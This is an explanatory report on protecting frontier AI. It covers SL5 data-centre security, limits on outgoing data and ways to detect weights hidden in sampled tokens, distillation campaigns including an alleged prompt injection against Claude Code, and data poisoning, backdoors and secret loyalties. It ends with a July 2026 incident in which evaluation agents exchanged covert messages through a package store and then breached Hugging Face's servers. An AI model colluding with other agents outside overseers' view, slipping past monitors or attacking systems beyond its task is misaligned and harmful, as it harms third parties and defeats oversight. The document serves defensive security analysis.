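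Buying from several makers helps, because an attacker then has to corrupt more than one. The draft recommends this only "where feasible". Where the market offers too little choice, a company has to rely on other precautions.

The draft also treats training data as part of the supply chain. It has companies hold all outside data in a separate staging area while automated tools look for planted examples, hidden instructions and other hostile content. People review what the tools flag. Companies also record which version of the screening software examined which data, so that they can scan it again when the software improves. They will probably need to, since Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

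### What a chip has to prove

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but it doesn't by itself protect them in use. As Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, running a model means multiplying the inputs by the weights, and the machine needs full access to both. Confidential computing addresses this exposure by confining the decrypted weights to a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot inspect.

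The Task Force's design seals the AI chip itself and treats everything around it as untrusted, including the host (the ordinary computer the chip is attached to). The process goes roughly as follows.

1. The maker builds a secret key into each chip, and this key serves as the chip's identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker has signed its internal software and records a digital fingerprint of what it loads.
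3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key. This is attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is answering and which software it is running.
4. The system that holds the weights checks the proof, and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip and its software are on the approved list.
5. The chip shuts the host out of its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. It encrypts the results before letting the host back in.

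When thousands of chips work on one model, they also have to check one another's identity and encrypt everything they exchange, or an attacker could read the data by tapping the cables between them.

Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host's main processor to protect their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could undo the chips' defences. Makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand, although an OC5 attacker might well try to open a chip and probe it.

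The third gap is that a chip may check that each operation is approved and still permit a harmful sequence of approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip checks that operations arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of these leaks data, alone or in combination. The second remedy needs no help from the chip maker but gives the company's own engineers more work.

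Even a perfect attestation shows only that approved software is running, and approved software can have flaws. Chip makers also have to design these features in before manufacturing, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate years earlier with suppliers that have many other customers.

### How long would the weights take to leave?

If all of this fails and an attacker controls a machine inside the enclave, one protection remains. A hardware device on the enclave's only outgoing line limits how much data can pass each second, whatever the software on either side tries to do. The minimum time to remove the weights is then

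T = 8S ÷ (c × B),

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, c is how many times smaller the thief can make them by compression, and B is the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

Model weights of 2 terabytes come to 16 trillion bits. Without compression (c = 1), the formula gives these times.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
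| 32 megabits per second | About 6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days |

At the fastest of these rates, the weights would be gone before the security team could organise a response. At the slowest, the team would have six months to detect the theft, and the stolen model would be six months out of date by the time the last piece arrived.

A defender has to allow for compression, though. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about sixteenfold with little loss of ability and think that a hundredfold may be possible for large ones. To keep the weights in for a full year against sixteenfold compression, the cap would have to be

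B = 16 trillion bits ÷ (16 × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 bits per second.

That is slower than a dial-up modem. At four bytes per token, it allows about 1,000 tokens a second for the whole company. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap. They say only that a company should choose one that makes theft too slow to be worthwhile, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

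### Why the design suits internal use

A popular public service cannot live with such a cap. If it sends customers a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs

1,000,000 × 4 × 8 = 32 million bits per second,

which is the middle row of the table. The company has to leave that much room for its customers, and a thief who controlled the line could use the same room to remove the weights in about six days, or in much less with compression. More customers make the problem worse, because the cap has to rise with the traffic while the weights stay the same size.

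When a company uses a model internally, its managers can decide what needs to leave the enclave. A reasoning model often writes pages of working before a short answer, and the enclave can send only the answer. It can average the results of a thousand experiments and send one table. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest letting the protected model write a brief plan, which weaker models outside the enclave then carry out. None of this would help when a customer has paid for a long document, because the whole document has to be sent.

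An air-gapped network also cannot serve the public, because it has no outside connections. A company could still sell access to weaker models from ordinary data centres, because it chooses which models need SL5 protection. RAND hoped that further research would make public service compatible with SL5, and recommended special hardware that holds the weights and exposes only a very limited interface. Nobody seems sure that this will work. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open problem whether a company at SL5 could keep serving its model at all.

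The arithmetic also helps explain a disagreement among RAND's experts about limits on outgoing data. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them useless and ruinous. The first group is right about a research enclave that sends out summaries, but the second has a strong case when the model serves millions of people.

### Checking answers on their way out

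For models that serve the public, researchers have looked for ways to make the outgoing connection less useful to a thief without slowing it for customers. The six-day figure holds only if the thief can use every outgoing byte for stolen data, but customers would then receive gibberish and complain. To avoid notice, the thief would have to hide the data inside answers that read normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect a server that smuggles out data through its choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. Computers produce these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. The company records the seed with every answer. A separate, trusted server then takes a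 random sample of answers, repeats the draws, and compares each token with the one the seed should have produced. Tokens chosen to carry data would cause mismatches.

Even an uncompromised server's output sometimes differs from what the trusted server expects. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way, and a thief can hide data only in these tokens. For a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information remained usable to a thief. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so removing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The check takes fairly little computation, because the trusted server processes a finished answer in a single pass, which is several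 times more efficient than generating it.

These figures hold only if the attacker has not also compromised the checking server or its records, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get data out, such as a radio signal. The tests used open models far smaller than frontier ones. They also did not establish how many small oddities, over how many answers, should set off an alarm.

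*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps a running score, starting at 1. (Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier paper.) The score rises when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than honest rounding would explain, and it can fall when an answer is clean. An alarm sounds at 200. Mismatches at near-ties count for little because honest servers produce them all the time. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The mathematics limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and serving software stay as they were during calibration. A real service changes both regularly, so the monitor would need recalibration.

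The monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew it did better, because they could confine themselves to near-ties. On one of the four models, the monitor missed such a thief in every trial, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At a million tokens a second, that rate would take

16 trillion bits ÷ 30,000 bits per second ≈ 17 years

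to remove 2 terabytes uncompressed, or about one year with sixteenfold compression. The trials stopped after 250 answers, and a longer watch might do better. Small secrets are a different matter. An encryption key of 256 bits would need only about 8,500 tokens at that rate, or some 30 answers of the length in the tests. Companies should therefore keep valuable keys off the machines that write the answers.

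Brown and colleagues studied watermarking the weights as a fallback for when every check fails. They found that a watermark is easy to add and reasonably hard to remove.

### Sabotage and outages

An enemy may prefer to wreck a model or switch it off rather than steal it. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more attractive as rival countries' models become equally good, since a state then gains little by stealing a competitor's model but a great deal by delaying the competitor. If AI is by then improving AI quickly, a delay of weeks could decide the race. She also worries about quiet sabotage that wastes a company's computing power for months before anyone notices.

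Outages matter for public safety too. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that US government and defence systems now rely on AI so heavily that a data centre outage could endanger vital national functions.

The Task Force's standard aims to protect integrity and availability along with confidentiality, but the three pull against one another. RAND's benchmark openly ranks secrecy above availability: if a critical system breaks, nobody may plug in an outside device to diagnose it. The paired encryption devices raise the same problem. They "fail closed", so when one breaks, the line goes dead instead of carrying readable data. If each device works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work

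0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of the time,

and the line is down for about 17 hours a year instead of 9. A saboteur who only wants to cut the link also has two devices to choose from. The Task Force has not settled how to provide spares safely, or how to stop one attack on power, cooling or fire suppression from disabling several secure areas at once.

Even responding to an attack is expensive in an AI data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring tools built for office networks may not keep up with the volume of traffic, and that every hour spent isolating suspect machines wastes costly computing time. A manager with a training run to finish therefore has a strong reason to delay isolating them. The standard lets companies choose some of their building rules based on whether they fear sabotage as well as theft, so a site could protect its secrets well but still be easy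 to disrupt.

### What remains unsolved

**Training across several sites.** When a company spreads one training run over distant data centres, the sites must exchange adjustments to the weights. For a model with 2 terabytes of weights, one full set of adjustments is also 2 terabytes, which a capped line might take months to send. The draft's alternative is to carry encrypted drives between sites. Carrying one 2-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a line of 185 megabits per second, but each delivery arrives a day late, and the courier becomes a target. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible. The June text of SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists as unresolved whether any long-distance line can be safe from the strongest states. If one can, the rule against connecting enclaves could be relaxed.

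**Vetting by private companies.** An employer can ask for the same personal history that a government clearance requires, but can use only sources legally open to private firms, which a trained spy will have prepared for. State laws in California and Illinois also make close monitoring of staff difficult. In June the SL5 Task Force split its approach in two. Its *Personnel Screening* describes a formal partnership, in which the government investigates staff, and a private system called SenL. The partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legislation, while companies can start SenL without waiting. Thiergart doubts that ordinary government clearance would suit the industry, because it is slow and many essential researchers are not American citizens.

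**Help from the state.** Government contractors can buy encryption devices that meet a higher standard than any sold commercially, and may get some chips from specially vetted factories. Other companies have neither option. Official guidance is at an early stage. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a government framework for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft published the same month, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic measures, which is a much more modest aim than SL5.

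### Is protection against OC5 possible at all?

Some of RAND's experts thought such protection hopeless, which is understandable. The defender has to keep the chips, software, building, suppliers and hundreds of people secure for years, while the attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses.

Another objection, a practical one, is that companies will balk at both isolation and slow research, build something cheaper, and call it SL5. The draft makes this possible because a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The Task Force admits that it doesn't know how much assurance this gives compared with government inspection.

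Thiergart replies that defences can make an attack far more expensive even if they cannot make it impossible. She concedes that no design would contain a superintelligent model for ever, and hopes to gain time for better solutions. Her argument from cost is a good one for theft by states, because a leading cyber power can mount many OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 efforts for a handful of top priorities. A data centre that only a billion-dollar effort could breach would therefore withstand nearly all the operations that threaten it.

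The reply is untested, however, because no company has announced that it runs a site built to this design, or that a state has tried to break into one. It also depends on companies finishing such sites in time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the present course automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

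## What can rivals copy without stealing the weights?

A rival can learn a good deal from the answers a model gives customers, even if the developer keeps the weight file perfectly secure. The rival can also hire people who know how the model was built. Neither method triggers an alarm on the weight enclave's outbound connection. How much a developer should spend on guarding weights therefore depends partly on how much rivals can learn in these other ways.

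### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. For each prompt x and answer y, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This total is large when the student gives a low probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3, and one it gave an 80% chance adds 0.22. After training on millions of answers, the student writes code or works through a problem much as the teacher does.

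The student is still a different model, with its own weights and often its own architecture. Parameter extraction is more ambitious, because the attacker tries to work out the teacher's weights from its answers. This is easy with a toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight, since the answer to an input of 1 is the weight. But in a frontier model, a vast number of weights affect every answer, and the customer sees only the words that come out. RAND's 2024 scores put extraction beyond the reach of criminals and insiders. The terms can be confusing, because *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses "model extraction attacks" as another term for distillation.

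| Route | What the rival ends up with | What the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Access to answers, and computing power to train a student |
| Parameter extraction | Some or all of the original weights, worked out from answers | Huge numbers of queries, ideally with the probabilities behind each answer |
| Weight theft | An exact copy | A break-in, an insider or a leak |

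Distillation is also an everyday technique that developers use to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is also common outside China. American companies object when rivals distil their models in breach of the terms of use, often through accounts opened under false pretences.

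### What the American agencies allege

On 8 September 2026, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that they have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation itself "legitimate and useful" but object to the scale of the companies' activity, its targets and the evasion of access rules.

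Most of the methods hide who is sending the requests. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that strip out details about the user. They also use a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around the developers' bans on certain countries. If a developer blocks one path, software switches the requests to another. Teams buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them to lower the price.

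Rivals most want to copy a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, because a student model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

In the advisory, the agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. RAND notes that the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself disclosed. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

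There is reason to treat the advisory's model-by-model lists with care. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The developers' own figures still support the general charge.

None of the six companies immediately replied, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had answered earlier accusations by saying that it trained V3 on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, Shepparton News reported. Those web pages could still have contained ChatGPT's answers. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless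 allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as neutral and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. But many Chinese models are openly published, so a company can distill them without using a false account.

### What the developers counted

Anthropic had published its own numbers in February. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Google reported a smaller campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Uren, and OpenAI also made accusations.

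Anthropic's totals work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so the campaign becomes obvious only when somebody connects the accounts.

The volume of data is also small. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens of four bytes, the whole haul would be

16,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes,

or about 3% of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. A service that sends out a million tokens a second produces that much in about four and a half hours. Limits on outgoing data, which are so useful against weight theft, can't stop distillation without stopping the business.

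### Defending the answers

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. They also recommend sharing information with cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each one. Finally, they recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is worth less.

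Altering answers is the most controversial of these because detectors make mistakes. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector will flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers, who will then get worse answers without knowing why. Stan (2026) raises this danger in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillers may also be harder to fool than customers because, according to the advisory, they already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

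Anthropic had already apologised in June for hiding safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model from users, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It had chosen hidden safeguards because they could be targeted narrowly and shipped quickly, but concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic is open about what its more recent defences restrict. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", introduced in October, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning by stopping users from editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic also limits the transfer of conversations from advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards. Because of these restrictions, honest customers may need to change programs that shorten or rewrite long conversations.

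Some evidence suggests that such defences work. Z.AI has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, and a single unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. New American limits on computing power may push the release back further. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. An article in Just Security argues that technical defences have not been enough and that the US government should impose sanctions. As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

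### Why ideas leak more easily than files

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models can apply that knowledge to every model it builds afterwards. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, covers this kind of secret, including methods for training a model, improving it after training, and running it cheaply. Unlike stolen weights, which can be used at once, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a rival that has these, the method may be worth more than any one model.

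Ideas are hard to guard because many are short enough to pass on in conversation. RAND gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Researchers also have to know an idea to use it, so it ends up in code, documents, slides and people's heads. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

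Most of RAND's 44 attack vectors come from its earlier work on weights. Six are new, including reading over somebody's shoulder, watching or listening from outside a building, drawing secrets out in conversation, and the risk from former employees. Even OC1 amateurs could carry out several of the 44, because these exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference. They met in May 2025, when AI agents did less of the research than they do now, but the report already warns that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal one team's secrets to another.

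The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know any one of them and nobody knows them all. Suppose each person who knows a method has an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year. The chance of a leak in any one year is then 87% if 200 people know the method (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but 18% if only 20 do.

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. A company can protect its weights and methods at different levels, such as strong protection for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

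| Level | How the company divides its secrets | What researchers have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary access rules | Monitoring software on important machines |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it | Approved messaging channels, managed phones, security training |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | No personal devices or removable drives, limits on copying and screenshots, spot checks |
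| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, and the operating system enforces the boundaries | Remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected methods, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

ISL1 and ISL2 require little more than good practice. The higher levels interfere with research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and ISL5 forbids this for the most sensitive ideas. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights. Its experts mostly agreed on the drawbacks and benefits of strict measures, but disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them.

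Linwei Ding's case shows how ordinary this kind of theft can look. Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages on the company's AI chips and the systems that join them into supercomputers. Prosecutors said that he pasted text from company files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year from May 2022, and while at Google he also worked with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

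ISL3's limits on copying between programs, and its software for detecting sensitive files as they leave, are aimed at this sort of behaviour. They would not stop an engineer from remembering one good idea and taking it to a new job. Prosecutors would struggle with that case too, because there would be no trail of files like the one Ding left.

### Is guarding the weights pointless, then?

A sceptic can put these facts together into a strong argument. Rivals can buy much of a model's ability through distillation for the price of subscriptions. The methods leak through staff, papers and gossip. The cost of catching up also falls quickly: RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, and with no change in the price of computing, a training run that costs $300 million today would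 cost

$300 million ÷ 2³ = $37.5 million

two years later. And anyone who waits can download something similar for nothing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap that AISI measured in hacking ability, 6 to 10 months, was also short. On this view, a company that spends years building SL4 or SL5 protection slows its own research in order to defend a lead that will disappear within a few months anyway.

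The sceptic is right about models that are no better than ones already on the internet. There is little point in heavily guarding their weights, and the EU's code of practice exempts models less capable than one that anybody can download. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for the most capable models.

A few months can matter a lot when a model is dangerous. If a new model can break into well-defended networks, companies need to find and fix their own flaws before an open-weight model catches up. Weight theft could cut the time they have to the few hours it takes to copy the file. Months would matter even more if AI were rapidly speeding up AI research, the situation SL5 is designed for.

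The lag depends partly on how easily rivals can distil and how much computing power they can get. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Protecting answers better could lengthen the lag further, but an attacker who can no longer distil has more reason to try to steal the weights.

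Distillation also tends to produce an incomplete copy. A student learns only from answers to the questions its developer thought to ask, and those answers show the teacher's chosen tokens but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A student could still overtake its teacher, because it can learn from several teachers and its developer can improve it with original research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us", reported by the Associated Press (2026), is therefore too strong.

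Rivals must be able to query a model to distil it, which is a more decisive limit. Developers keep some of their strongest models for internal use or a few chosen customers. For those models, good weight security blocks the main way to get a copy, and the sceptic's argument that rivals can distil a model instead of stealing it hardly applies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Stolen weights are no safer, and they give the thief all of the model's abilities, including any the developer had chosen not to offer to the public. The thief can also learn some of the developer's methods from the weights, so protecting the weights helps protect those methods too.

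Developers still have good reasons to publish some models' weights. Published weights help researchers and small firms, and they let a hospital or a small country run a model without depending on a foreign company that could raise its prices or cut off access. They also make it harder for a few firms to control the technology. RAND takes no side on which methods companies should share, but points out that a technique that improves medical reasoning raises different questions from one that makes weapons easier to build. Publishing weights also raises different questions depending on what the model can do.

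A developer that publishes a model's weights can first test the model, remove dangerous knowledge from it, and wait until others have had time to prepare, whereas a thief does none of this. A developer that keeps its weights secure can still publish them later.

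## What if someone tampers with the model, or the model itself is the threat?

An attacker who secretly changes a developer's model, rather than stealing a copy, can harm everyone who uses it, and users may go on trusting it for months. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a coding model that adds subtle flaws to programs whenever it detects an American customer. If most firms rely on the same few coding models, a spy service could reach many firms by corrupting one model instead of breaking into each firm separately.

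If an attacker gives a model a political slant, testers can find it by asking about politics, because the slant shows up in answer after answer. A backdoor is harder to find because it doesn't affect the model's behaviour until its trigger appears. The worst case is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable enough for this but might be soon.

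### How much poison does it take?

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, or inserting chosen examples into the data a model learns from. An attacker can do this without access to the developer's systems. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, which let users get around the model's safeguards. Publishing such text costs almost nothing, but the attacker cannot tell in advance whether it will get past the developer's filters.

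One might expect bigger models to be safer, because a few bad documents make up a smaller share of their data. Anthropic researchers tested this on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. As Banerjee and Aarne report, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor across that whole range. Suppose each model trains on 20 tokens per weight, and each planted document is 1,000 tokens long. The planted text then makes up

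250,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.002% of the smallest model's data, but only

250,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0001% of the largest model's.

The largest of these models is still far smaller than a frontier model, so the result only suggests that the number stays flat at frontier scale. A separate study of 24 frontier models also suggests this, because the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

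So few documents are very hard to find by reading. If a training set holds a billion documents and staff read 100,000 of them at random, the chance that they see even one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

Automated filters scan all the data, but they must be told what to look for. In tests of an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked and what the backdoored behaviour looked like. Work on "inductive backdoors" found that a model can learn both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from data that contains neither.

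Phantom Transfer targets post-training data, the smaller sets of examples that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its main training. Most of this data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less strictly for that reason. Outsiders may also be able to poison it where a company trains on customers' ratings, since anyone can give a thumbs-up to a bad answer.

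### Poisoned downloads

People who download a model also trust the software that comes with it. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), a repository posing as OpenAI's topped Hugging Face's list of trending models and delivered information-stealing software to 244,000 users. Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. The platform scans uploads for malicious code, but this repository held only a loader that fetched the harmful program when the user ran it.

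The furniture shop's precaution of comparing a download's fingerprint with the publisher's would not have helped. The fingerprints would have matched, because the fake publisher had posted exactly the file it meant to post.

### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data and files came from | Material from a source that later proves bad, and every model trained on it | Poison in a source that everybody still trusts |
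| Cryptographic signing | A file that someone swaps or alters after the developer signs it | Anything that went wrong before the signature |
| Reproducible training | Weights that don't follow from the recorded data and code | Poisoned data, because the repeat run learns from it too |
| Testing | Sabotage, political slant, and triggers that testers think of | Triggers that nobody tries |
| Monitoring during use | Openly harmful actions | Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake |

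Signing works best against an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of the weights and checking the signature at every later stage. They worry less about cruder edits, such as random changes to the weights, because these make the model's error rate jump, and developers already log that rate throughout training.

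Reproducible training is the most thorough check on the list and the least practical. Repeating a $300 million run costs another $300 million. A developer could instead divide the run into 1,000 equal stretches and repeat ten of them for 1% of the cost, but if an attacker interfered with a single stretch, the check would have a 1% chance of including it. Rounding differences also keep the repeated weights from exactly matching the originals, so someone has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

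Triggers are hard to find by testing because there are so many possible ones. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten lower-case letters. A tester who tried a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all, and would first have to know that the trigger was ten letters long. An attacker can also require two triggers together and choose one that never occurs in the developer's tests, such as the name of a particular government office.

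### Could there be levels for integrity?

RAND's five levels rank defences against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. To start filling this gap, they ask NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for every stage of a model's life. They also want teams from the intelligence agencies to test companies' infrastructure, and specialist firms to try to poison frontier models. They rank states as the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stolen data.

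RAND's method of matching defences to classes of attacker would need some changes to cover data poisoning, including grading a company's data as well as its physical and network security. Amateurs rarely steal weights because they cannot get into a developer's systems, but poisoning a public web page requires no such access, so even an OC1 attacker can attempt it against any developer that trains on the open internet. A company could satisfy every SL5 rule on physical and network security and still train on poisoned text because, as Thiergart and colleagues concede, no available screening is good enough against a skilled attacker.

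It would also have to cover senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Few employees could stop an executive who wanted a model with a secret loyalty.

### When the insider is a program

The attackers Banerjee and Aarne list also include an AI agent that has picked up goals its developer did not intend and might tamper with the training of its successor. The agent would not have to break in, because developers give agents accounts, code and computing power to do research.

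Threat models written for human staff assume things about people that aren't true of AI agents. Employees fear prison, and an outsider who wants their help has to find and bribe them one at a time. They also differ from one another, which is why many companies require two people to approve a sensitive action. If each approver has an independent 1% chance of approving a harmful request, both will approve it once in 10,000 times. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they might both approve it almost once in 100 times.

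Agents also work around the clock, and a company may run tens of thousands of them at once. Anything an agent writes down can remain after it finishes, and the next agent can find it.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, though they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store.

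Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The agents found one another by leaving messages in the package store. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

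According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one server. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the agents to the breach on 20 July.

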